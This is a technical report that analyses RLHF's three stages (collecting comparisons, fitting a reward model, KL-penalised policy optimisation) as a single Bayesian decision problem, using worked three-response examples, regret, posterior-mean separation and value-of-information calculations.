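# Preference Collection, Reward Learning and Policy Optimisation as One Decision Problem

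## The three stages of preference-based alignment

Preference-based alignment is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. It starts from a model that has learned to predict how text continues by training on a very large body of text, but a model that does this well may still answer questions badly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which such a model might continue with more questions about capitals. Developers would rather train the model on a measure of good answers, but nobody knows how to write that measure as a formula. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, so these methods use those judgements instead.

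The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. First, people read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Each of these labels is called a comparison. Second, developers fit a function to the comparisons. This function, called the learned reward or reward model, gives every response a number, which is higher for responses that people would probably prefer. Third, developers train the language model to produce responses with a high learned reward, while a penalty keeps it close to the starting model. RLHF became widely known when OpenAI used it for ChatGPT in 2022.

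In standard preference-based alignment, each stage takes the result of the previous one as given. Reward learning uses whatever comparisons exist, and policy optimisation treats the learned reward as if it were the real goal. We need to define each stage exactly to work out what is lost by separating them.

### The language model as a policy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these:

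π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards for its actions. In this field, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. A language model is a policy whose situations are prompts and whose actions are whole responses. The model before preference training is the reference policy, written π₀ below.

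Most reinforcement learning problems run over many steps. In one of Lambert's examples, a thermostat switches a heater on or off, and the resulting room temperature is the starting point for the next decision. Standard RLHF has only one step. The developer draws a prompt from a fixed collection, the model writes one response, a single number scores the whole response, and the episode ends. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe this as a contextual bandit problem. A "bandit" is a slot machine, where the player pulls one arm and gets one payout, and "contextual" means that the player sees some information, here the prompt, before choosing. This one-step description suits a single exchange. It fits less well when the model holds a long conversation, or runs a program and then reads the output, because an early choice affects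 what comes later.

An example with one prompt and three possible responses is small enough to compute by hand. Response A is decent, and the reference policy gives it probability 0.60. Response B is better and has probability 0.38, while response C is poor and has probability 0.02. Their true rewards are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. The true reward is a function, r(x, y), that measures how good a response really is for the people concerned. It is known in this made-up case, but in practice nobody observes it, and even the existence of one such function is an assumption.

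The three-response case is also unrealistically small. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. That allows more than 10⁵¹⁰ different sequences of 100 tokens, which is too many to score individually.

### From comparisons to a learned reward

Liu and colleagues give a simple example of a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on several language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, and the label records only that it beat the first. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that two responses may both be wrong, with the preferred one merely less wrong than the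 other.

In preference collection, people compare answers instead of scoring them directly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early experiments people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that in synthetic tests comparisons were almost as useful as absolute numbers. Comparing answers is also easier than writing a good one.

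To get from labels to rewards, one needs a choice model: an assumption about how the true reward determines the probability of each human choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In this model the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ is

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

σ is the logistic function, which equals one half when the two rewards are equal and approaches 1 as the first reward increases relative to the second. In the running example, people prefer B to A with probability σ(1) = 0.731, A to C with the same probability, and B to C with probability σ(2) = 0.881. So even with no labelling errors, more than a quarter of the labels on the pair A and B rank A above B, although B has the higher reward.

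Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each response's reward plus a random disturbance and picks the response with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities match the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Other noise would give another curve, so the logistic shape is a modelling choice. There is good reason to doubt it when the difference in reward is large. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, observed that people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate however obvious the better option is, whereas in the formula the error rate shrinks towards zero. They therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the probability of preferring B to C from 0.881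 to 0.843 and caps it at 0.95 for any difference in reward.

Fitting the reward is then ordinary maximum likelihood. Write y⁺ for the preferred response in a comparison and y⁻ for the other. Developers choose the learned reward r̂ that makes the observed labels most probable, which means maximising

Σ log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) )

with the sum running over all comparisons. Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 73 choose B. The best-fitting difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds, log(73/27) ≈ 0.995, very close to the true difference of 1. Had 80 of them chosen B, the estimate would have been log 4 ≈ 1.386. The disagreement among people does real work here, because it is what reveals the size of the gap. If all 100 had chosen B, the likelihood would keep rising as the estimated gap grew, and no finite number would fit best.

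The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change any prediction, so comparisons alone cannot determine the absolute level of reward.

For real language models, the learned reward is a large network. Developers usually build it by copying the language model and replacing the part that predicts the next token with a small output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and response. They then train the whole network to maximise the likelihood above. Lambert reports that developers commonly go through the data only once, since further passes tend to overfit. Liu and colleagues note that training only the last layer, with the network's internal features held fixed, reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

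### The penalised objective and its best policy

With a reward in hand, the obvious plan would be to train the policy for the highest expected reward. In the example this means always answering B. Developers rarely do exactly that. They subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the reference policy, and maximise

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward of responses that the policy π produces. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

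KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

with the sum running over all responses y. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows large when π gives high probability to responses that π₀ almost never produces. (Readers who consult the literature should know that Lambert calls this direction of the divergence "reverse" and Zeng and colleagues call it "forward". The formula is the same.) The number β sets the price of departure. With many prompts, J is the average of this quantity over prompts.

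Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses varied. It also keeps them similar to the responses that people labelled, where the learned reward is more trustworthy. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty was also part of the task itself, because labellers judged only how positive or vivid a text was and the researchers relied on the reference policy to keep it coherent and on topic. If the true reward were known perfectly, a penalty that only guards against errors in the learned reward would have no purpose, but a penalty that stands for something people want would still have one. The usual analysis counts the stated penalty as part of the goal without addressing this distinction.

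This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Writing out both terms of J gives

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ].

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), one can move the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

The expression in square brackets is a positive weight for each response. The weights do not add up to 1, so call their sum Z and divide by it:

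Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), and π⋆(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now π⋆ is a proper policy. Putting Z · π⋆(y) in place of the square brackets turns the objective into

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, because a divergence is never negative, and equals zero only when π = π⋆. So π⋆ is the unique best policy, and its value is β log Z. This policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

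For the running example with β = 1 the arithmetic looks like this:

| Response | True reward | Reference probability | Weight | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 · e¹ = 1.631 | 0.366 |
| B | 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 · e² = 2.808 | 0.630 |
| C | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 · e⁰ = 0.020 | 0.004 |

The weights add up to Z = 4.459, so the best achievable value of J is log 4.459 ≈ 1.495. The reference policy has zero penalty and an average reward of 0.60 · 1 + 0.38 · 2 = 1.36. The best policy has an average reward of 1.625 and a penalty of 0.130.

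The best policy still answers A more than a third of the time, even though B is plainly better, because of the penalty. A policy that always answers B earns reward 2 but incurs a penalty of log(1/0.38) ≈ 0.968, which leaves J at 1.032, lower than with no training. With β = 0.5 the best policy gives B a probability of 0.823; with β = 10 the probability is only 0.405, barely above the reference policy's 0.38. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, so no value is natural in itself. Ziegler and colleagues first rescaled their learned reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

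For a real model nobody can compute Z, since the sum runs over every possible response. Developers approach π⋆ step by step. The policy produces responses, the learned reward scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that responses with high scores become more probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm in the early work on language models, limits how far each adjustment can go. Ziegler and colleagues checked how close this gets to the exact solution in a case where they knew the reward, a classifier that rates how positive a text is. They estimated π⋆ by drawing many texts from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(reward/β). After two million training samples, the number in their main experiments, PPO still fell well short of the optimum, and longer training closed most of the gap. Imperfect optimisation is therefore a source of loss in its own right,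 separate from any error in the reward. (One can also read the formula for π⋆ backwards, from policy to reward, and so skip the separate reward model; this is the idea of direct preference optimisation.)

### Regret

So far r in the objective has been the true reward. Developers have only r̂, so what they actually maximise is the same expression with r̂ in its place, and the policy they obtain may be the best one for the wrong function. To measure the damage one evaluates that policy by the true reward. Regret is the gap between the best possible value and the value obtained:

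Regret(π) = J(π⋆) − J(π)

where both terms use the true reward and the stated penalty. The last step of the derivation gives it a second form for free: regret equals β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). A policy has low regret exactly when it lies close, in this particular sense, to the policy that a developer with perfect knowledge of r would have chosen.

The reference policy in the example has a regret of 1.495 − 1.36 = 0.135, which is the most that preference training could gain here. A badly trained policy can easily do worse than the reference. For example, always answering B has a regret of 0.462. Regret also puts every kind of mistake on one scale, because the losses from too few comparisons, a poor choice model and an optimiser that stops early are all shortfalls in the same J. A learned reward can be inaccurate in many places and still lead to a policy with no regret, as long as the errors do not change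 the final choice. Reward models are judged on their own by how often they predict held-out labels, which does not measure whether their errors change that choice.

### Where the procedure came from

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human preferences to train systems to play video games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which showed better behaviour, that the two were equally good, or that they could not tell. A network fitted to these labels with the Bradley-Terry formula supplied the reward. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time was enough to learn most of the tasks they tried, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and it is unclear how one would write a reward for that by hand.

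Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2019 and added the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Their labellers chose the best of four texts, and the fitting formula extends Bradley-Terry from two options to four. For writing style, 5,000 such choices were enough for people to prefer the trained model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. For summarisation, models trained on 60,000 labels learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had been judging something other than the intended quality, probably because copying is quick to check. Further fitting to those labels would not have corrected the problem.

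*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the version that became standard. It also has three steps, but divides them differently. The first trains the model to imitate answers that people wrote, on about 13,000 prompts, and the resulting model serves as the reference policy. The second covers both collecting comparisons and fitting the reward, on 33,000 prompts, and the third is policy optimisation, on 31,000. About 40 contractors did the labelling. They preferred responses from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion, and when the trained model was the same size as GPT-3, they preferred it 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly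 their labellers and researchers, so "the people concerned" in this report's definition of the true reward were a few dozen people.

### Comparisons in 2026

Developers still collect comparisons, but these now supply only part of the training signal, and language models make some of them. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong language model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. If he is right, AI labels pose the harder problem, because collecting more data averages out noise but does not remove a shared bias. The leading companies have not disclosed how they mix the two in their latest models, though Lambert reports that the industry still regards human data as a substantial competitive advantage.

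For some tasks, an automatic check has replaced the learned reward. A program can test whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether a piece of code passes its tests, and the third stage uses the result directly, without any comparisons. Lambert describes this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" as the newest main component of the training that follows initial text prediction, with a fast-growing share of the computing budget. Rubrics extend this approach to tasks without a single right answer. For a prompt that asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, a rubric might require exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture. A language model then grades the response against those requirements.

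The recipes combine these methods in different proportions. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million example answers, then about a million comparisons, then automatic checks on roughly 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied far more on automatic checks to train its reasoning model R1, and added reward models for general preferences in a final round to refine the model. By 2026, leading models go through many rounds of training, so the single pass from comparisons to reward to policy is now better seen as a unit that developers repeat. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty to keep the policy near a reference policy.

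## The three stages as one decision under uncertainty

Nobody observes the true reward, so a developer has to choose a policy while unsure how good it is. Decision theorists had a method for such choices long before language models. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) applied it to prenatal testing in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. The tests raise the risk of miscarriage, so whether a woman should take one depends on how she weighs that risk against the chance of having a child with Down's syndrome. Standard practice was to recommend testing to every woman over 35. Chajewska and colleagues instead started from a probability distribution over the woman's utility function, the numbers that say how good each outcome is for her. Their algorithm picked the question whose answer would most improve the decision, then updated the distribution with her answer. It stopped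 asking questions once the expected loss from its recommendation fell below a threshold.

They argued that working out what someone wants and deciding on her behalf are "two parts of one process". Preference-based alignment has the same structure, with responses in place of medical outcomes and a policy in place of a treatment plan.

### The joint problem

The full problem has these parts:

- The prior p(r) is a probability distribution over possible true rewards before any labels arrive.
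- The design q lists the comparisons that people will make, and c(q) is their cost, in the same units as reward.
- The labels ℓ come from the choice model, which gives their probability P(ℓ | q, r) under each candidate reward.
- The posterior p(r | q, ℓ) is the updated distribution. By Bayes's rule it is proportional to P(ℓ | q, r) · p(r).
- The policy π is the developer's final choice.
- The loss is the regret of π under the true reward, plus c(q).

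As a small example of the update, suppose the reward of B minus the reward of A is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and three people all choose B. Each label is e ≈ 2.718 times as probable if the difference is 1 as it is if the difference is −1. The odds in favour of 1 therefore become e³, about 20 to 1, and the average difference rises from 0 to 0.905. If the difference could be any real number, maximum likelihood would give no finite estimate of it from the same three labels.

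Write J(π; r) for the penalised objective computed with reward r. The best result a developer can expect is then

max over q of { E[ max over π of E[ J(π; r) | q, ℓ ] | q ] − c(q) }.

The innermost expectation averages over the rewards that remain plausible after the labels are collected. The developer picks the policy with the highest average. The outer expectation averages over the possible labels, because the developer chooses the comparisons before seeing any labels. This expression maximises value instead of minimising regret, but both give the same answer because the value of the best policy for each r, averaged over the prior, does not depend on q or π.

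Each stage of the standard procedure handles one piece:

| Part of the expression | Stage | Standard practice |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of q | Preference collection | Uses whatever comparisons exist |
| Distribution of r given q and ℓ | Reward learning | Keeps one best-fitting reward r̂ |
| Choice of π | Policy optimisation | Maximises J(π; r̂) |

The expression lets the developer choose all the comparisons at once. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, lets each answer affect the next question. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision maker never sees the underlying state and acts on a probability distribution over it. In Boutilier's version the hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. Asking a question costs something and changes only the distribution, while making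 a decision ends the process. If W(p) is the value of holding beliefs p, then, leaving out a discount factor that Boutilier includes,

W(p) = max{ max over π of E[ J(π; r) ], max over q of E[ W(p after the answer) ] − c(q) }

where q is now a single question. So the value of a comparison depends on the policy that the developer would choose after each possible answer, and the stages are not independent in general. The last one, however, needs surprisingly little from the others.

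### Why the average reward is enough

Suppose the labels are in and no more will come. Only the innermost problem remains, which is to choose π to maximise the expected value of J(π; r). For one prompt,

E[ J(π; r) ] = E[ Σ π(y) r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) r̄(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = J(π; r̄)

where r̄(y) is the posterior mean, the average reward of response y over the posterior. The expectation passes through the sum because the probabilities π(y) are fixed numbers once the developer has chosen a policy. The penalty does not contain r at all. For a fixed policy, then, J is linear in the reward apart from a constant, and averaging J over rewards is the same as computing J at the average reward. The best policy is the one from the previous section with r̄ in place of r:

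π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r̄(y)/β) / Z.

The separation argument is that reward learning can pass policy optimisation a single number for each response, and policy optimisation can treat those numbers as the true rewards without any loss. The rest of the posterior, including its uncertainty, is not needed.

In the example with three responses, again with β = 1, the rewards of A and B are known to be 1 and 2, but C's reward is now 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Its mean reward is 0.5, so its weight is 0.02 · e^0.5 ≈ 0.033. The weights add up to 4.472, and C receives probability 0.033/4.472 ≈ 0.007. The policy gives C the same probability as it would if C's reward were certain to be 0.5.

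Other ways of using the same beliefs do worse:

| Rule | Probability of C | Expected J |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the mean reward | 0.0074 | 1.498 |
| Best policy for the most probable reward (C worth 0) | 0.0045 | 1.497 |
| Average of the best policies for each possible reward | 0.0441 | 1.455 |

Averaging the policies gives C far too much probability. The ideal policy if C is worth 5 would produce C 40% of the time, so even with a weight of one tenth it adds 4% to the average. The rule based on the mean still has a regret of 0.471 if C is worth 5 and less than 0.001 if C is worth 0, or 0.048 on average. No policy has a lower average regret under these beliefs, so only more information could reduce it.

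The result is older than preference-based alignment. Chajewska and colleagues described the rule of acting on the mean utility as well known, and Boutilier noted that it follows from linearity. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), applied it to learning a reward from behaviour. They observed which actions an expert took in which states and assumed that the probability of an action grows exponentially with the total reward it leads to. Combining this with a prior gave them a posterior over reward functions. They then asked which policy minimises the expected loss, where the loss is how far the chosen policy's value falls below that of the best policy for the true reward.

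Ramachandran and Amir's setting has many steps, so a policy's value is a discounted sum of rewards along its path. For a fixed policy, this sum is linear in the rewards, because the policy and the environment determine how often each state comes up and the rewards only multiply those frequencies. The policy that is best for the posterior mean reward therefore has the highest expected value from every starting state. Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem for every p-norm of the losses across states. Their proof establishes it only when the losses are added up (p = 1), since the expected loss in each state does not determine the expectation of, for example, the largest loss. That limit does not matter here, because the alignment objective averages over prompts.

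They also separated choosing a policy from estimating the reward for its own sake. The best estimate depends on the error measure. It is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. In the running example, C has a median reward of 0 and a mean of 0.5, so a reward model with the lowest absolute error would be the wrong one to optimise.

### The premises

The argument depends on a correct choice model. Suppose developers fit the Bradley-Terry formula, but people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. Then 70.8% of labels favour B over A instead of 73.1%. As labels accumulate, the posterior narrows around an estimated difference of 0.885, so its mean is wrong too, because the true difference is 1.

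Reward learning must also deliver the posterior mean, whereas the standard procedure, as Liu and colleagues describe it, passes on the reward with the highest likelihood. The two are close when labels are plentiful and the posterior is narrow, but they can differ widely for responses that few people have compared. How much the difference matters depends on the odds. It has little effect in the table above, but if C is worth 5 with probability 0.4, the most probable value is still 0 while the mean is 2, and acting on the most probable value loses 0.019 instead of 0.001.

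Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), argue that the most probable reward is a better choice than the posterior mean. Their example has five states in a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise; the other returns to the left end. The expert always tries to move right, which is optimal. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the posterior mean led to a policy that stays at the left end once there, while the most probable reward led to the expert's policy. Choi and Kim could also compare the two methods in four settings with larger simulated grids and the correct prior. There, policies based on the posterior mean lost between 0.50 and 2.21 in value, while those based on the most probable reward lost between 0.16 and 0.77.

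These results are consistent with the theorem, under which the posterior mean has the lowest loss on average over an accurate posterior. Choi and Kim's experts never made mistakes, but the model used to interpret their behaviour assumed that they sometimes did. The posterior therefore gave some probability to rewards that the behaviour had ruled out, and these rewards shifted the mean. Estimating the mean by random sampling added further error. The results still count against the mean in practice, because every choice model for human labels is somewhat wrong, and a wrong model can degrade the mean more than it degrades a single best fit.

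Another premise is that the data do not depend on the policy. The innermost problem takes the posterior as given. If people label responses that the policy produces, changing π changes the future labels, and π then also appears in the outer part of the expression.

Finally, the argument assumes that nothing more is learned while acting. Otherwise, a response can be worth giving for the information it reveals. Answering C once, with certainty, has an expected J of 0.5 − log(1/0.02) ≈ −3.41, which is 4.91 below the best policy. But if this one answer revealed C's true reward and the same prompt came up many times, each later answer would gain 0.048 on average, and the total gain would exceed the initial loss after about 103 further prompts. A policy chosen using only the mean reward would never include this experiment. Assistance games drop the assumption, since the machine keeps learning the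 goal as it acts.

The linearity also depends on the loss. A developer who subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward to protect against the worst case is no longer maximising expected J. Under the premises above, such a penalty can only lower the expected value, so it is justified only if one of those premises fails or the developer has a different aim.

### When learning should be kept free of preferences

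Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whatever it will be used for. A trained network, however, has limited data and capacity, and its training objective affects which distinctions it learns. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) examines whether the losses from different mistakes should be included in that objective or in a decision rule applied afterwards.

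Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a response is acceptable. Showing an unacceptable response incurs a loss of 3 and withholding an acceptable one incurs a loss of 1, so the best rule is to show a response when the probability is at least 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A developer can train the classifier to give accurate probabilities and apply the 0.75 threshold later, or weight errors on unacceptable responses three times as heavily during training and show responses that score above 0.5. With perfect learning, the two designs make identical decisions.

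With imperfect learning they can differ. Suppose the first classifier gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 equally often. The system shows the responses at 0.9, and the average cost is 0.2. Now suppose the weighted training produces a classifier that discriminates less well, with scores that correspond to true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Neither reaches the threshold of 0.75, so the system shows nothing and the average cost is 0.5. Moving the threshold does not help, because the classifier no longer separates good responses from bad ones well enough.

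Gans proves that, under three conditions, training a classifier separately from preferences is at least as good as building preferences into its objective, for every decision that depends on the same yes-or-no fact. First, training must behave as if it balanced the expected loss against a cost of learning. Second, building preferences into the objective must reduce the value of extra information to the learner, which Gans calls a diminishing value of information. Third, one of the two resulting classifiers must be more informative than the other throughout. In the proof, each classifier does at least as well on its own objective as the other would, and adding these two inequalities cancels the cost of learning. It follows that the classifier trained with preferences must be the less informative one. Less information never helps someone who chooses the best action for each probability, because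 the value of a decision problem is a convex function of the probability.

The case for separation depends mainly on the condition on the value of information, which is sensitive to how the weights are scaled. For weighted log loss (the usual classification loss with a weight on each kind of error), Gans shows that the condition holds only if neither weight exceeds 1. Weights of 1 and 1/3 satisfy it, but weights of 3 and 1, which have the same ratio, reverse it. Under the other assumptions, weighted training would then produce the *more* informative classifier. Scale matters because multiplying the whole loss by a constant changes how it compares with the cost of learning. Gans says the condition needs checking in each case, so separation is a sensible default for such classifiers but not a general rule.

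The result also assumes that someone applies the right threshold afterwards. Gans cites a study of radiologists who received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system and often overrode them with their own less accurate judgements. To model this, Gans assumes that using the tool takes attention in proportion to how much information it gives. Building preferences into training is then better when the attention saved is worth more than the information lost, or when people would ignore the more informative tool. This reversal requires that users cannot simplify the output themselves. A developer could often avoid the reversal by training for accurate probabilities and then displaying a plain recommendation.

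Gans's theorem covers scoring and filtering. It does not extend directly to RLHF, which changes how often the model produces good responses, and Gans treats that case separately. If the learned reward is right and the objective stays fixed, training the policy on that reward improves the outcome. If the weights on criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness may change after training, a policy heavily optimised for one set of weights does worse than a system that keeps the reference policy and selects the best response once the weights are known. The comparison is too favourable to the second system, because it ignores the need to generate and score many candidates to find the best response, though it does fit the premise about later learning. If the weights are known only after training, the developer should keep the mean score on each criterion, because a single combined mean reward is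 no longer enough.

### Choosing without an agreed prior

The nested expression begins with a prior over rewards, and people who disagree about what a model should do will probably disagree about the prior too. Chajewska and colleagues could estimate their prior from databases of other patients' utilities, but there is no equally direct way to estimate a prior over rewards for all the responses a language model might give.

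Sometimes the disagreement matters little. If one developer thinks C has a 10% chance of being worth 5 and another thinks 30%, their policies give C probabilities of 0.007 and 0.020. Acting on the first view when the second is right lowers expected J by only 0.005, because the reference policy rarely produces C and the penalty keeps it rare. A smaller β would make the prior more important.

Even agreement on probabilities would not be enough. Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, point out that doubling all of a utility function's values leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but doubling them under only one hypothesis changes the average across hypotheses. In the example, doubling every reward in the case where C is worth 5 gives rewards of 2, 4 and 10. Preferences between gambles over the three responses stay the same in that case, yet the probability of C under the best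 policy rises from 0.007 to 0.010. Fallenstein and Stiennon combine each hypothesis's probability and scale into one number, its "loudness". For the doubled hypothesis, it rises from 0.18 to 0.31. Boutilier (2003) likewise found that decisions based on average utility are sensitive to how each utility function is represented.

The Bradley-Terry model does supply a common scale. With the doubled rewards, people would choose B over A 88% of the time instead of 73%, so we could use labels to tell the two versions apart. But this scale measures how consistently people choose, so a trivial difference that everyone notices gets a larger gap in reward than an important question that divides people. Averaging rewards on this scale relies on the substantive and rather doubtful assumption that people choose more consistently when the difference matters more.

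Minimax regret, which Wang and Boutilier use, does not require a prior. It picks the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest. For the three responses, this gives C a probability of 0.102, about fourteen times as much as before, and the regret is 0.225 whether C is worth 0 or 5. Anyone who believes the 10% figure would expect a regret of only 0.048 from the mean-based policy. Minimax regret also requires deciding which rewards are possible, and adding the possibility that C is worth 10, however far-fetched, would change the policy again.

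Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, avoid a prior in another way. They assume that each response is either good or bad, that the true reward belongs to a known class, and that the reference policy produces a good response with at least some minimum probability. People mark which of several sampled responses are good, and the learner must then pick a good one from a new sample. Hanneke and colleagues prove that finite data can make this reliable for every reward in the class exactly when the class's "alignment dimension", a measure of its complexity, is finite. This dimension is the largest number of response pairs such that, however one response in each pair is labelled good and the other bad, some reward in the class fits the labels. Like the nested expression, this approach treats reward learning and the choice of response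 as one problem. The result establishes whether finite data can suffice, but a developer with a fixed set of labels still has to choose a policy. A prior, even a contested one, at least makes the assumptions behind that choice explicit.

### Whether the penalty belongs in the goal

The other objection concerns the KL penalty, since people asking questions don't care how far an answer's probability has moved from its value under an earlier model. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) objects that the definition of the alignment problem contains no rewards, so using a reward term plus a regulariser needs further justification. It proposes learning the target distribution of responses directly from preference data.

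Some writers accept the penalised optimum as the target. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) measures success by how close the trained policy comes to it, because maximising reward alone may hide a collapse in the variety of responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference policy as a "behavioral prior". It is a prior over responses, and the formula for the best policy looks like Bayes's rule, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. But π₀ does not represent beliefs about what people want, so it cannot replace p(r).

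The separation argument holds whichever view is right, because it requires only that the penalty not depend on the unknown reward. Replacing the KL term with any other function of the policy, or removing it, can change the best policy, but the posterior mean would still be enough to find it. Without a penalty, the best policy in the example always answers B and gets a reward of 2, while the penalised policy averages 1.624. Giving up the difference of 0.376 may be worthwhile if variety and fluency are valuable and the reward leaves them out. If they are not valuable, the difference is a loss that regret, as defined with the penalty, does not include.

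*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives two purposes for the penalty, preserving diversity and keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate. Diversity can be part of the goal, but the second purpose cannot, because an exact posterior mean already accounts for uncertainty about the reward. Using the penalty as a safeguard therefore makes sense only because real reward models do not output the posterior mean that the separation argument requires.

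## Choosing which comparisons to collect

Choosing the design q in the joint problem means choosing an experiment. Each possible comparison is a measurement with a cost and an uncertain result. Usual practice involves little choice. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) describes developers generating a few responses to each prompt and having people label either one pair or all of them. Because generating text is much cheaper than labelling it, the paper proposes generating many more responses and labelling only the most useful pairs. Which pairs are most useful depends on whether the aim is to learn the reward or to choose a good policy.

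### What an answer is worth

Write V(p) for the expected J of the best policy under beliefs p. By the separation argument, V(p) depends only on the mean rewards and equals β log Z computed with them. The value of information of a question q is

VOI(q) = E[ V(p after the answer) ] − V(p).

The expected value of asking a question is never negative, because the developer can always ignore the answer, and it is zero if no possible answer would change the policy. A question is worth asking on its own when this value exceeds the question's cost c(q).

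In the earlier case, only C's reward is uncertain. It is 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Acting now gives an expected J of 1.4978, with an average regret of 0.048. Learning C's reward exactly would remove all of that regret, so the information is worth 0.048.

People can only compare C with something else. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C beats B with probability σ(3) = 0.953 if C is worth 5 and σ(−2) = 0.119 if it is worth 0, so C wins 20% of the time overall. A win raises the probability that C is worth 5 from 0.1 to 0.47, and a loss lowers it to 0.006. The best J is 1.537 after a win and 1.495 after a loss. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the average is 1.5034, so one comparison raises the expected best J by about 0.006.

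Researchers often choose questions by information gain instead. This is the mutual information between the label ℓ and the reward,

I(ℓ; r) = H(ℓ) − E[ H(ℓ | r) ],

where the entropy H measures unpredictability in bits. The first term is how unpredictable the label is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would still be if we knew the reward.

| Question | Information about C's reward (bits) | Value (in J) |
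|---|---|---|
| C's exact reward | 0.469 | 0.048 |
| One comparison of C with B | 0.225 | 0.006 |
| One comparison of C with A | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| Another comparison of A with B | 0 | 0 |

One comparison of C with B provides almost half of the available information but only an eighth of the value. Ranking questions by information can also give a different order from ranking them by value. Suppose C were equally likely to be worth 0 or −5. Finding out which is correct would provide a full bit, more than twice the information in the first row, but the value of knowing would be only 0.002, because the policy would almost never produce C in either case.

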